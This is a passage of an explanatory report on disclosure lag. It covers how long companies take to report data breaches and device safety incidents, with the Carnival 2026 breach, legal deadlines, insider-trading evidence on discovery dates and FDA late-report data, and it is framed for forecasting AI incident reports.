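# Disclosure lag: how long organizations take to report technical incidents, and what that means for forecasting and verifying AI incident reports

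## Which dates make up a disclosure lag

Disclosure lag is the time between a technical incident and when someone outside the organization learns of it. The incident may be a theft of customer data, a faulty brake, a laboratory infection or an AI system failure. Regulators, victims and newspaper readers often learn of it on different days. Insurers that cover data theft have studied such delays closely, as have epidemiologists, who face similar delays before disease cases appear in statistics.

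A forecaster uses the lag to estimate whether an incident from March is likely to be public by June, and how many incidents from March are still undisclosed. An auditor checking whether a company reported on time needs to know when the reporting period began. Reporting duties for AI developers are recent and the industry's own record is short, so most of the base rates (how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases) have to come from older fields. Data breaches are a good place to begin because the law requires companies to record the dates.

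An incident can have six dates, which usually fall in this order:

1. The occurrence date is the day the incident happened or began. For a break-in that ran for months this may be an estimate. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, who worked with breach reports from eight US states, take the earliest possible day.
2. The discovery date is the day the organization says it learned of the incident. Outsiders can seldom check it.
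3. The regulator report goes to an authority, which may keep it confidential.
4. Notice to those affected is the letter or email to the people whose data or safety is at stake.
5. Public disclosure is the first time anyone outside the organization and its regulators can read of the incident. A journalist or the attacker may bring it about before the organization does.
6. The last correction is the organization's final change to its account of what happened and to how many people. Change Healthcare, a US processor of medical claims, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024. Its final notification, which confirmed 192.7 million people affected, came twenty months later, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026).

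Any two of these dates define a lag, and the same incident can seem to have been reported quickly or slowly depending on which two are used. Dominion National, a US dental insurer, reported a breach in June 2019 that had begun as early as 2010. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, count 3,222 days (almost nine years) from occurrence to report and 3,140 from occurrence to discovery, which leaves 82 days between discovery and report.

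Legal deadlines also start from different dates. As of June 2023, Washington State gave companies 30 days from the discovery of a breach to tell residents. Maine also gave 30 days, but counted them from when the company knew of the breach and had identified its scope, which can be weeks later. Companies listed on US stock exchanges have four business days to file a public notice. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material (important to investors), according to SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures*.

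Readers can't interpret a published average unless its author names both dates, and the average also depends on the sample. For incidents of 2018, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared averages from two groups. Clients of the US law firm BakerHostetler took 66 days from occurrence to discovery and 56 from discovery to notification. Users of Radar, a software platform for assessing incidents, took 21 and 27. Radar's users had bought a tool to speed up this work, which may help explain the gap. A forecaster who relied on only one of the two reports would be off by a factor of two or three for the other group.

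### The Carnival breach of 2026

Most of the dates are on record for a breach at the cruise operator Carnival Corporation in spring 2026. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 10 April as the day it occurred, 14 April as the day it was discovered and 27 May as the day Carnival notified customers. They list 5,995,277 people as affected.

CyberInsider's *Carnival Corporation probes data breach after claims of 8.7M records theft* (2026) reports that on 18 April an extortion group called ShinyHunters named Carnival on its website and threatened to release 8.7 million records. Carnival told the outlet that it had blocked unauthorized activity after a phishing incident "involving a single user account" and was still trying to understand the scope. Carnival "first determined" on 22 April that the intruder had copied personal information, according to a company notice quoted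 in teiss' *Nearly 6 million individuals affected in Carnival Cruise Line data breach* (2026). By 24 April anyone could download the data. *Carnival Data Breach* (2026), by Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their address appears in a leak, counts 7.5 million unique email addresses in it. Carnival did not confirm that the thieves had taken customer data until its letters of 27 May, according to CyberInsider's *Carnival begins notifying 6 million people of a data breach* (2026).

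| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began (10 April) | Carnival discovered it (14 April) | 4 |
| Carnival discovered it (14 April) | Extortion group named Carnival (18 April) | 4 |
| Intrusion began (10 April) | Carnival notified customers (27 May) | 47 |
| Carnival discovered it (14 April) | Carnival notified customers (27 May) | 43 |
| Carnival determined that data was gone (22 April) | Carnival notified customers (27 May) | 35 |
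| Stolen data was public (24 April) | Carnival notified customers (27 May) | 33 |

A database that tracks public disclosure would count Carnival as a fast case, at four days from discovery, while one that tracks notice to customers would record 43 days. The second figure is 43 or 35 days depending on which of the company's own dates starts the clock, so an auditor should ask for both dates. The Maine notice does not give the day Carnival filed it. The date of the last correction is also missing, because on 27 May Carnival Corporation (2026) described its analysis of the stolen data as ongoing.

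The Texas attorney general has since announced an investigation, according to Route Fifty's *Texas investigates 2 major data breaches* (2026). Carnival took longer to report an earlier breach. It noticed suspicious email activity in late May 2019 and reported the breach about ten months later, according to the New York State Attorney General's *Attorney General James Recovers $1.25 Million for Consumers* (2022).

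### Median, mean and percentiles

A forecaster needs the whole distribution of lags, because a single case may not be typical. The mean is the sum of the lags divided by their number, and the median is the middle lag when they are sorted by length. If five invented incidents became public after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 2,000 days, their median lag is 30 days and their mean is 420, although none of them took close to 420 days.

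Real lags follow a similar pattern. Xu and Nguyen collected 2,123 breach reports that companies filed with California's attorney general from 2012 to 2020. They computed the figures below, in days, from the reports that gave the necessary dates. A quarter of cases had lags at or below the 25th percentile, and three quarters had lags at or below the 75th.

| Lag | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Mean | Longest |
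|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to discovery | 0 | 20 | 96 | 102 | 3,140 |
| Discovery to report | 25 | 44 | 76 | 62 | 539 |
| Occurrence to report | 47 | 102 | 223 | 190 | 3,222 |

The mean time to discovery was 102 days, but more than three quarters of these breaches were discovered faster than that. Xu and Nguyen conclude that the mean is unreliable here. The Dominion National case alone adds about a day and a half to the mean time from occurrence to report but does not change the median.

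The mean and median differ most for the time from occurrence to discovery, which has no natural limit. In BakerHostetler's *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 1,250 incidents from 2025, the median for this stage was 3 days and the mean 29. From discovery to notification, the median was 59 days and the mean 62. An intruder can stay hidden for years, and state-sponsored spies often go undetected for more than a year, but legal deadlines start to apply once a company knows of a breach. That probably explains much of the difference between the two stages.

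Percentiles are preferable mainly because forecasting questions usually have a closing date. To estimate the chance that a breach beginning today will appear on California's list within 223 days, a forecaster could start from the table's 75%, then adjust for the company and the age of the data. The mean doesn't provide such a probability. Medians also have a limitation, which is that the medians of successive stages do not add up to the median of the whole. In the California data, the stage medians of 20 and 44 days sum to 64, while the median from occurrence to report is 102. Missing dates explain some of that gap, since more than a third of the reports lack the dates needed to compute the time to discovery, but the sum would be unreliable even with complete records. A forecaster who needs the lag from occurrence to report should look for that figure directly.

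### Incidents missing from the record

The 75% above also assumes that the breach will eventually reach the list, and that the list is complete for the period. Right truncation is the gap in recent data caused by incidents that have happened but are not yet public. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, explain that it shortens measured delays because a case enters the data only after its second date has arrived, so the slow cases are still missing. It also distorts counts. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, found that an apparent recent decline in cyber incidents became an increase once they allowed for reports still to come.

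Right truncation goes away with time, but the never-disclosed share, the fraction of incidents that will never become public, does not. Breach laws often require notice only above some threshold of harm or number of people, and Avanzi and colleagues observe that companies are reluctant to disclose more than the law requires. When Australia replaced voluntary breach reporting with a mandatory scheme, notifications rose by 712% in a year, which gives some idea of how much had gone unreported.

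### Reasons for waiting, and the case for an early warning

Companies most often explain the weeks between discovery and notice by saying that they do not yet know the scope. Carnival cited a "thorough and time-consuming analysis" of the stolen data. This explanation has some merit. BakerHostetler's clients finished their forensic investigations in a median of 23 days, well short of the 59 days to notification, so the slow part seems to come after the technical work, when somebody has to go through the files to find out whose names are in them.

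Delaying disclosure can also protect people for a while. When intruders are state-sponsored, BakerHostetler advises companies to find every foothold before closing any, because an intruder who notices the investigation may take more data or cut off key systems. That investigation can last two months or longer. Similarly, announcing a software flaw before a patch exists tells attackers where to look. This reason for delay no longer applies once the fix is ready, but publication does not always follow promptly. According to *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), 46.27% of the protracted flaws studied were delayed in entering the US National Vulnerability Database, in some cases because maintainers did not know the procedure well. These delays left systems exposed even after a fix existed.

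Police requests are another ground for delaying disclosure, though a narrow one under US securities rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, a listed company may delay its filing only if the US Attorney General determines in writing that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

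Litigation may also lengthen the lag, though companies rarely mention it. Troy Hunt, the security researcher who runs Have I Been Pwned, suspects that disclosure lag is growing partly because class actions now follow a breach almost at once, so companies write with a future court case in mind (Hunt, 2026). He calls the evidence anecdotal. BakerHostetler reports more lawsuits from people whose data was not in the incident, which fits his theory but doesn't show that fear of such suits delays any notice.

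Hunt would like companies to send victims a short warning within days and the details later. Working out each victim's jurisdiction and exactly which details leaked takes time, but extracting the email addresses from a stolen file is easy, and Hunt has now done it for a thousand breaches. Without an early warning, Carnival customers who found their address on Have I Been Pwned had no confirmation from the company, and Hunt relays a complaint that Carnival was telling people there had been no breach. European regulators already expect a similar approach when companies report breaches to them. Under European Data Protection Board guidelines, summarized in Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines*, companies should notify the authority before the risk assessment is complete and supply the rest in phases.

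The argument for early disclosure is strong when the data is already circulating. From 24 April, criminals had access to Carnival's data, so the company's silence kept only its customers uninformed. The argument is weaker while an intruder is still inside the network or a flaw is still open, because even a vague warning may do harm. Early notices also carry provisional figures, so a forecaster should expect faster disclosure to bring more corrections.

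## How long companies take to disclose security breaches

US companies typically disclose a data breach three to six months after it began, and one to two months after the day they say they discovered it. About one in ten large breaches takes more than eighteen months to disclose. Regulators in countries with short deadlines often hear about breaches within days.

### Published figures

The newest broad US figures come from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which collects the breach notices that companies file with 14 state attorneys general and the federal health department. Its 2025 notices cover 4,080 separate breaches. Among those with known dates, companies most often took 91 to 180 days to notify, and fewer than 10% would have met the 30-day limit that California has since set.

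Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, tracks a narrower group of incidents, more than 2,600 ransomware attacks on US organizations since 2018. In these attacks criminals encrypt the victim's files, often after copying them, and demand payment. The mean time from the intrusion to the victim's report of a breach was 4.1 months. Law firms were slowest at 6.4 months. Schools and universities took 4.8, government bodies 4.1 and healthcare providers 3.7. The trade press has repeated these numbers widely. For example, The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Organizations Take 3.7 Months To Announce Ransomware Data Breaches* repeats Comparitech's figure and is not a separate measurement.

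Jia, Pan and Shan (2026) studied the largest sample, 19,255 breaches from 2005 to 2024, in their conference paper *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches*. They estimate that companies took about 79 days longer to report a breach by an insider, such as an employee who steals records, than one by an outsider.

An older series from the research firm Audit Analytics covers listed companies and measures disclosure time from the discovery of the breach. Companies that disclosed breaches in 2020 took a mean of 53 days and a median of 37, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The ten-year mean was 67 days. Discovering the breaches had taken a mean of 44 days and a median of 16.

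Two regulators outside the US publish data on how soon companies report to them. In the second half of 2024, 52% of reports to the Australian regulator arrived within 10 days of the organization learning of the incident, according to the OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report* (2025). In the UK, companies made 62% of their reports within the 72-hour legal limit in the first quarter of 2024, according to Fieldings Porter's *ICO statistics on data security incidents*.

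The table sets these beside three sources from the previous section.

| Source | Sample | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | US breaches notified in 2025 | Probably occurrence | Notice | Most common: 91–180 days; under 10% within 30 days |
| Comparitech | 2,600 US ransomware attacks since 2018 | Occurrence | Breach report | Mean 4.1 months |
| Avanzi and colleagues | Larger breaches (over 500 residents of a state), 2012–2021 | Occurrence | Regulator report | 80% within a year, 90% within 18 months |
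| Xu and Nguyen | California, 2012–2020 | Occurrence | Regulator report | Median 102 days, mean 190 |
| Jia and colleagues | 19,255 US breaches, 2005–2024 | Occurrence or discovery | Public report | Insider breaches 79 days slower |
| Xu and Nguyen | California, 2012–2020 | Discovery | Regulator report | Median 44 days, mean 62 |
| BakerHostetler | The law firm's clients, 2025 | Discovery | Notification | Median 59 days, mean 62 |
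| CFO, from Audit Analytics | Listed companies, disclosures of 2020 | Discovery | Public disclosure | Median 37 days, mean 53 |
| OAIC | Australia, July–December 2024 | Awareness | Regulator report | 52% within 10 days |
| Fieldings Porter | UK, January–March 2024 | Discovery | Regulator report | 62% within 72 hours |

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the variation in lag estimates comes from the choice of start date. Intruders entered the systems of the US company Stock Development in April 2023, the company noticed them in March 2024, and it sent letters in January 2025. Comparitech's method, which starts at the intrusion, gives a lag of 21 months, while Audit Analytics' method, which starts at discovery, would give 10.

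Privacy Rights Clearinghouse probably counts from occurrence too, because state registers seldom publish a discovery date. Of the eight states that Avanzi and colleagues studied, only Maine does. If the Clearinghouse does count from occurrence, its figure of under 10% includes time when companies did not yet know of the breach, so it understates how ready they are for a 30-day rule. Xu and Nguyen's California data suggest that about 30% of companies would have met a 30-day deadline counted from discovery, which is still not many.

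Jia and colleagues measure lag sometimes from occurrence and sometimes from discovery, and their figures are inconsistent. The text gives a mean lag of 59 days and a median of 30, but their simplest regression, which only separates insider breaches from all others, has a constant of 152 days. That constant is the mean lag for non-insider breaches, so the overall mean can't be 59 if both numbers describe the same data. The 152 is closer to what other researchers find when they count from occurrence. The 59 and the 30 are therefore unsuitable for forecasting. The insider effect is more usable, but only as an average. The full model, which includes sector and state, explains 1.4% of the variation in lags, so knowing that an insider was responsible barely helps predict how long a particular company will take.

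The samples also contain different kinds of breach. Of the 595 breaches in the Australian figures, 170 resulted from human error, including 71 in which someone emailed personal information to the wrong person. The median number of people affected by such an email was one. A company can work out what happened with a misdirected email in an afternoon, without the file review that slows ransomware cases. The Australian 52% therefore can't show that Australian companies are quicker than American ones with comparable breaches.

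Studies disagree on whether companies take longer to disclose larger breaches. Avanzi and colleagues, using state filings, find that they do. Companies reported 90% of small breaches (fewer than 250 residents of a state) within a year and nearly all within eighteen months. For larger breaches, the figures were 80% and 90%. The earlier *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) reports no apparent relationship between size and delay, but it measured delay roughly up to when someone submitted the breach to a public database. Contributors are likely to notice a huge breach sooner, which could cancel out a slower response by the company, so the state filings are better evidence. Some huge breaches did take a long time to become public. Uber's breach of October 2016, which exposed 57 million records, became public in November 2017.

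The evidence for ranking sectors is even weaker, and the sources disagree about healthcare. In Comparitech's data, healthcare organizations disclosed fastest, about two weeks sooner than businesses. In Jia and colleagues' data, which include every type of breach, healthcare organizations took about 20 days longer than general businesses, the paper's comparison group. Government bodies took about 80 days longer than that group, and schools and universities about 47 days longer. Financial organizations did not differ from general businesses.

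#### Recent years look fast

Comparitech's mean disclosure time rises from 2.1 months for attacks in 2018 to 5.1 months for 2023, then falls to 3.7 for 2024. The fall is at least partly an artifact of right truncation. When Comparitech collected the data, victims who would take ten months to report a December 2024 attack had not yet done so, so the sample included only the quick reporters from late 2024. The effect is clear in the few attacks from 2025, which have means of 1.25 to 3 months depending on the industry. Comparitech expects the 2024 figure to rise and recommends using 2023's. Rankings of ransomware gangs by disclosure time have the same problem. Victims of Lynx and RansomHub appear to report quickly, at 2.6 and 3.2 months, but many of those gangs' attacks were recent.

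Sorting breaches by the year of disclosure, as Audit Analytics does, avoids this form of the problem, because a breach from 2018 that is disclosed in 2020 counts in 2020 with its full lag. But each year then mixes old and new breaches. If attacks are becoming more frequent, a larger share of those breaches are recent, and recent breaches can only have short lags.

Avanzi and colleagues instead estimated how many reports had yet to be filed and added them to the data. After that correction, lags had lengthened for larger breaches in California and small breaches in Indiana and Maine, three of the four largest groups they studied. They measure lags in calendar quarters and count the quarter of the breach as one. The mean for larger California breaches rose from 2.8 for those at the start of 2012 to 3.4 for those at the end of 2021, or from roughly five and a half months to seven. For small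 Indiana breaches until 2017, companies had filed 80% of reports by the end of the second quarter on this count. For those in 2021, this took until the end of the fourth. Across the states, the share of reports filed in the same quarter as the breach fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. The reason is unclear because most states do not publish discovery dates. Intruders may have stayed hidden longer, or companies may have taken longer to report breaches they knew about.

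#### Very late disclosures

Some of the longest lags began with a company concluding that little or no data had been stolen. Ventura Orthopedics, a California medical group, suffered a ransomware attack in July 2020 and believed that it affected one patient. It sent notification letters 38 months later, the longest lag in Comparitech's data, after further investigation showed that more patients were affected. Exela Technologies, a business services company, sent letters in June 2024 about an attack from June 2022. Two months before the letters, a criminal group had listed Exela on its site, using data that the group's predecessor had stolen. In cases like Exela's, the disclosure date depends on what criminals do with old files, which statistics on corporate response times can't predict.

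Other organizations knew about a breach early but still took a long time to notify people. DISA Global Solutions, which screens job applicants, discovered unauthorized access in April 2024 and began notifying people in February 2025. The city of Long Beach, California, took 17 months to send formal notices after a breach in November 2023. Both attributed the delay to the investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Data breach victims more often than not face delays in critical notifications*. Journalists picked these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how common such delays are.

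### What starts each legal clock

| Rule | The clock starts when the company | Time allowed | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU and UK data protection law) | becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours where feasible | The data protection authority |
| Australia's Privacy Act | has grounds to suspect a serious breach | 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable | The authority and the people affected |
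| HIPAA (US health privacy law) | discovers the breach | 60 days | The people affected, and the federal health department if there are 500 or more |
| California's SB 446 | discovers the breach or hears of it from someone else | 30 days | The people affected |
| Washington State | discovers the breach | 30 days | The people affected, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 |
| SEC (US securities regulator) | decides that the incident is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing |

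HIPAA's 60-day reporting limit runs from the discovery of a breach, as The HIPAA Journal states. Comparitech incorrectly describes it as running from the breach itself, which can be months earlier. A hospital that reports 200 days after an intrusion may be within the law if it discovered the intrusion on day 150.

Companies can sometimes take longer than the legal deadline to notify individuals. In Washington a company may go past 30 days if the police ask it to wait, or if it needs the time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems, according to the law firm Constangy. California's new law, which took effect in January 2026, has similar exceptions. The exception for determining scope matters most, because that step is usually the slowest. Washington's deadline for notifying the attorney general is firmer. A company must report within 30 days even if it lacks some of the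 facts, and send updates later. HIPAA works in much the same way, and healthcare companies often file a placeholder figure of 500 or 501 victims while they count.

The SEC's deadline of four business days is the easiest to misread, because it runs from the company's finding that the incident is material, which can come weeks after discovery. Suppose a company discovers a break-in on Monday 2 March 2026 and concludes on Friday 27 March that it is material. The company can file as late as Thursday 2 April, 31 days after discovery, and still be on time. The rule requires companies to assess materiality promptly. But the analysis depends on the facts of each incident and is nearly always protected by legal privilege, as Morrison Foerster notes, so an outsider usually cannot tell when the company decided or whether it could have decided sooner.

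A company may also disclose an incident before deciding whether it is material. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K is for material incidents, and SEC staff encourage companies to file these voluntary notices under a different item, usually Item 8.01. Collecting only Item 1.05 filings will therefore miss some of the earliest disclosures, while collecting both will mix voluntary notices with filings made under a deadline.

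### Whether deadlines shorten lags

US evidence that deadlines set in days shorten disclosure lags is thin. Comparitech found that the mean lag after ransomware attacks was 3.9 months in the 17 states with such deadlines and 4.2 months in the rest, a difference of about nine days. Wyoming, the District of Columbia and North Dakota had the longest lags, between 6.3 and 7.3 months, and none of them sets a deadline in days. However, of the five states with the shortest lags, only South Dakota sets one.

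This comparison could miss a real effect of deadlines. Breach laws apply according to where the victims live, so a company in a state without a deadline often has to meet another state's deadline for customers who live there. Comparitech's lags also include the time before discovery, which notification deadlines don't shorten. On the other hand, states with deadlines may have faster reports for other reasons, such as having more large companies with lawyers on hand.

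Reporting within the quarter in which a breach occurred fell in every state that Avanzi and colleagues examined, even though Maine introduced a 30-day limit in September 2019 and Washington cut its limit from 45 to 30 days in March 2020. Again, this measure includes the time before discovery, and the pandemic began around the same time, so the decline cannot show that the shorter limits failed.

Reports to regulators are better evidence that deadlines speed up reporting. In the year to March 2018, before the GDPR applied, UK companies in the general business, financial and legal sectors took an average of 60 days to identify a breach and another 21 days to report it. Out-Law, a legal news service, published these averages, which cover 181 breaches that the companies reported voluntarily. Reporting appears to have been much quicker after the GDPR introduced a 72-hour deadline. Beyond Encryption,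 a security vendor, tallied the regulator's data for 2023 and found that 57% of reports arrived within 72 hours and 79% within a week.

Some of this improvement must come from a change in what companies report. A mandatory scheme brings in thousands of minor incidents that nobody would have reported voluntarily, and half of those in early 2024 involved fewer than ten people. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, given how many reports now arrive within three days. But the 72-hour rule only speeds up the report to the authority, and the public may hear much later.

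Late reporting is also common where regulators don't punish it. Of 32,541 breaches that companies reported in the UK between 2019 and late 2022, 37% missed the 72-hour deadline, and the regulator had never fined anyone for lateness alone, according to Mishcon de Reya's *More than one third of personal data breaches reported "late" to ICO* (2022). The 37% is slightly too high because, when a company gives a discovery date without a time, the regulator's staff enter midnight at the start of that day (ICO, 2024). A breach found at 3 p.m. on Monday and reported at 10 a.m. on Thursday took 67 hours to report, but it would be recorded as 82 hours and counted as late. The data also leave out some cases that the ICO moves to a separate system, possibly including the larger and more serious ones, which a forecaster would most like to see.

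In its *2024 Data Breach Report*, the Washington State Attorney General's Office proposes cutting the state's limit for notifying consumers to three days. It cites research that victims of identity theft lose 21% less if they notice within the first week. That research is about when people notice the misuse, so an earlier letter helps only if it prompts them to check. The office also points out that companies with European customers already work to a 72-hour limit. The comparison is a little loose because the European limit covers a preliminary report to an authority, while the Washington proposal covers letters to consumers.

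### Whether the stated discovery date is true

A shorter deadline gives companies a stronger reason to say they discovered a breach later than they did. Nearly all the deadlines above, and every lag measured from discovery, depend on a date the company supplies. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, tested those dates by checking whether company insiders had already begun selling shares.

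Lin and She started with 250 material incidents between 2010 and 2021 for which companies had disclosed a discovery date. Executives who know of an undisclosed breach have a reason to sell before the share price falls, so a burst of selling before the stated date suggests that someone already knew. Lin and She tracked insider sales from 45 trading days before each stated date to 45 trading days after it. Sales rose sharply from the tenth day before the date to the last day before it, then returned to normal. In 24% of the incidents, there were extra sales before the stated discovery, worth about $1 million on average.

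Insiders sell shares for many reasons, including a bad month for their whole industry. Lin and She therefore paired each attacked company with one in the same industry that had never had an incident and was similar in other respects, such as the cybersecurity expertise on its board. They compared how sales changed at both companies over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences, so that industry-wide changes would cancel out. Non-routine sales at the attacked companies were still significantly higher in the ten days before the stated date. The sellers avoided a loss of 4.8% over the following 180 days.

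Several other patterns fit the idea that companies move the date to gain time. Suspicious cases were more common when the incident was severe and when the company faced a disclosure deadline. They were less common at companies with strong internal controls or a high risk of being sued. Suspicious companies tended to file near the end of the permitted period, and their notices described repairs in more detail.

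This evidence is all indirect, and Lin and She call it "suggestive" in the abstract of *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*. The 24% is the share of incidents with unusual selling, not a measured rate of false dates. Some companies would show extra sales in any ten-day window by chance, and others may have moved the date without anyone selling. Part of the pattern could also have a more innocent explanation. A security team may see strange activity on the 1st, an executive may hear about it on the 3rd and sell, and the company may formally conclude on the 14th that it has been breached. The executive would have a serious legal problem, but the company could give the 14th in good faith. The return to normal sales after the stated date fits both explanations, since a company that has just recorded a breach would usually stop its insiders from trading.

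Two earlier studies make it more plausible that insiders do trade on this kind of knowledge. *Insider Trading Ahead of Cyber Breach Announcements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) found significant insider selling before companies announced breaches, which saved chief executives an average of $90,431. That selling could have come after the breaches were discovered, so it doesn't show whether companies reported their discovery dates honestly. A 2019 study, also on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is more relevant to that question. It found that insiders sold more as the discovery approached at companies that withheld news of an attack, while insider trading stayed flat at companies that disclosed theirs.

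The possible error is modest on average for a forecaster. If all 60 suspicious companies had moved the discovery date by ten trading days, or two calendar weeks, the mean lag from discovery across the 250 would be too short by 3.4 days. The true shift could be longer, since an insider may wait before selling. Two weeks matters a great deal to an auditor, because it can make a 40-day lag look like a 26-day one, which would meet a 30-day deadline. The method works only for companies with traded shares whose insiders have to report their sales.

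### Percentiles for forecasting

Lags measured from when a breach occurred suit most forecasting questions. The middle column below gives the measured shares. The last column gives estimates, based on judgement, for a large US breach beginning now. These estimates allow for the slower reporting that Avanzi and colleagues found up to 2021, on the assumption that lags have not shortened since.

| Time since the breach began | Measured share reported | Suggested range |
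|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Under 10% (notices of 2025) | 5–10% |
| 100 days | About 50% (California, 2012–2020) | 35–50% |
| 220 days | About 75% (California, 2012–2020) | 60–75% |
| 1 year | 80% (larger breaches, 2012–2021) | 75–85% |
| 18 months | 90% (larger breaches, 2012–2021) | 85–95% |

A reasonable estimate of the median time between discovering a breach and disclosing it is 45 to 60 days. The three medians in the first table are 37, 44 and 59 days, and the 59 is the most recent. The middle half of the California lags ran from 25 to 76 days. There is no good published figure for the slowest tenth of disclosures, but the DISA case shows that a lag of ten months is possible.

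The table also gives a rough estimate for older breaches. Of every 100 large breaches that eventually reach a state's list, about 20 are still missing after a year, and companies report about 10 of those in the next six months. A breach that has gone unreported for a year therefore has about a 50% chance of being reported in the next six months, provided it is ever reported. This estimate is fragile because it depends on the difference between two rounded numbers. If companies reported 82% of these breaches within a year and 89% within 18 months, instead of 80% and 90%, the chance would be 39%.

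The percentiles are less certain than the sample sizes suggest. When one supplier is breached, each of its clients may have to file its own report, as happened after the 2017 breach at the travel technology company Sabre. Dozens of entries in a state register can therefore share a single cause and have similar lags. Lags can also be unusually long across a whole period. For breaches that began in the third quarter of 2016 or the first quarter of 2020, the mean lag in California was about six weeks longer than the trend. A forecaster with a question closing in three months should probably use a wider range than the table gives.

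Counting breaches that are never disclosed would lower every figure in the table. If they made up a fifth of all breaches (a hypothetical figure), the 80% disclosed within one year would become 64%.

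## How long makers and operators take to report safety incidents

In the US, makers and operators of dangerous equipment have from one hour to 30 days to report a safety incident, depending on the industry. Of the four cases below, only medical devices have good figures on how many reports arrive late. For the other three, the evidence comes from the rules and from individual failures.

### Medical devices

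US medical device manufacturers normally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that one of their devices has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 initial reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022.

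The study measured the time from the day the manufacturer said it learned of the event to the day the FDA received the report. That leaves out the time a hospital or patient took to contact the manufacturer. The manufacturer supplies the first date, as companies do for data breaches. The last column below is calculated from the study's counts.

| Time to reach the FDA | Reports | Share of all reports | Share of reports with usable dates |
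|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% | 84.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% | – |

Some of the invalid dates have the FDA receiving the report before the manufacturer had heard of the event. Everhart and colleagues put reports with invalid dates in a separate category instead of guessing their lags. If all of these reports were on time, the on-time share would be 86%, and if all were late, it would be 71%. The share that took more than 180 days would likewise be between 9% and 25%.

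Of the reports with usable dates, 600,497 (16%) are known to be late, and this is the better base rate. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, opens with a larger figure of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, which includes 685,094 without usable dates.

#### Why the late reports matter

Two thirds of the late reports took more than 180 days. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about devices in the highest risk class were late, compared with 6.9% in the lowest, according to BMJ Group. Manufacturers do seem to report deaths sooner than other events. About 7% of all death reports were known to be late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But manufacturers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive, so the count of 1,004 late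 death reports is probably too low.

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports. Becton Dickinson sent 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1% (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of late reports, or about 42,000. Its maker had steadily sent on-time reports, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device.

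A high on-time share can hide a serious problem. Suppose a pump maker reports 900 routine faults within 30 days but takes a year to report 100 cases of overheating. Its on-time rate is 90%, but anyone who searches the database for overheating during that year won't find these cases. Reports filed in batches can also mislead forecasters, because a sudden jump may come from a company clearing a backlog of old incidents. A model that treats each report's lag as independent of the others will be too confident about next month's count.

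In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators whose foam was breaking down. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

#### Reasons for lateness

Everhart and colleagues could not tell why manufacturers reported late. They suggest that some may have knowingly withheld information and others may have needed time to verify what happened. Verification could plausibly explain a delay of some weeks, but it is less likely to explain the reports that took more than six months.

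Becton Dickinson has a different explanation. Its spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the reports came from a review of 2 million service records, not from customer complaints. The records dated back to 2018, and the company reviewed them in connection with a March 2020 inspection. If that is right, the company had evidence of these events in its files but had not recognized them as reportable. Any organization that keeps large logs could have the same problem, and its "discovery date" would then depend on when somebody reads them. The explanation covers at most a quarter of the late reports. Without Becton Dickinson's, about 449,000 late reports remain, or one in ten of all reports in the study.

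The study's 30-day test is also lenient. Manufacturers have only five working days to report when a device needs urgent action to prevent substantial harm, but MAUDE does not mark these cases, so some reports counted as on time may have been late. Limits outside the US can be shorter than 30 days. The EU allows 10 days for deaths and 15 for most other serious incidents, Canada allows 10 days for deaths, and China requires notice of a death within 24 hours, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*.

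MAUDE also does not list every event separately. For decades the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. It announced the end of that program in 2019 but kept allowing summary reports through exemptions it never published, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). Kenner describes a newer study in The BMJ, which found that 11% of the summary reports wrongly stated that they covered a single event, leaving nearly 12,000 events out of the count. That is small compared with the millions of reports in MAUDE, but it could matter a great deal for the devices concerned.

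### Nuclear power plants

Operators of US nuclear reactors must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within hours. The limits appear in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the online text of the federal rule:

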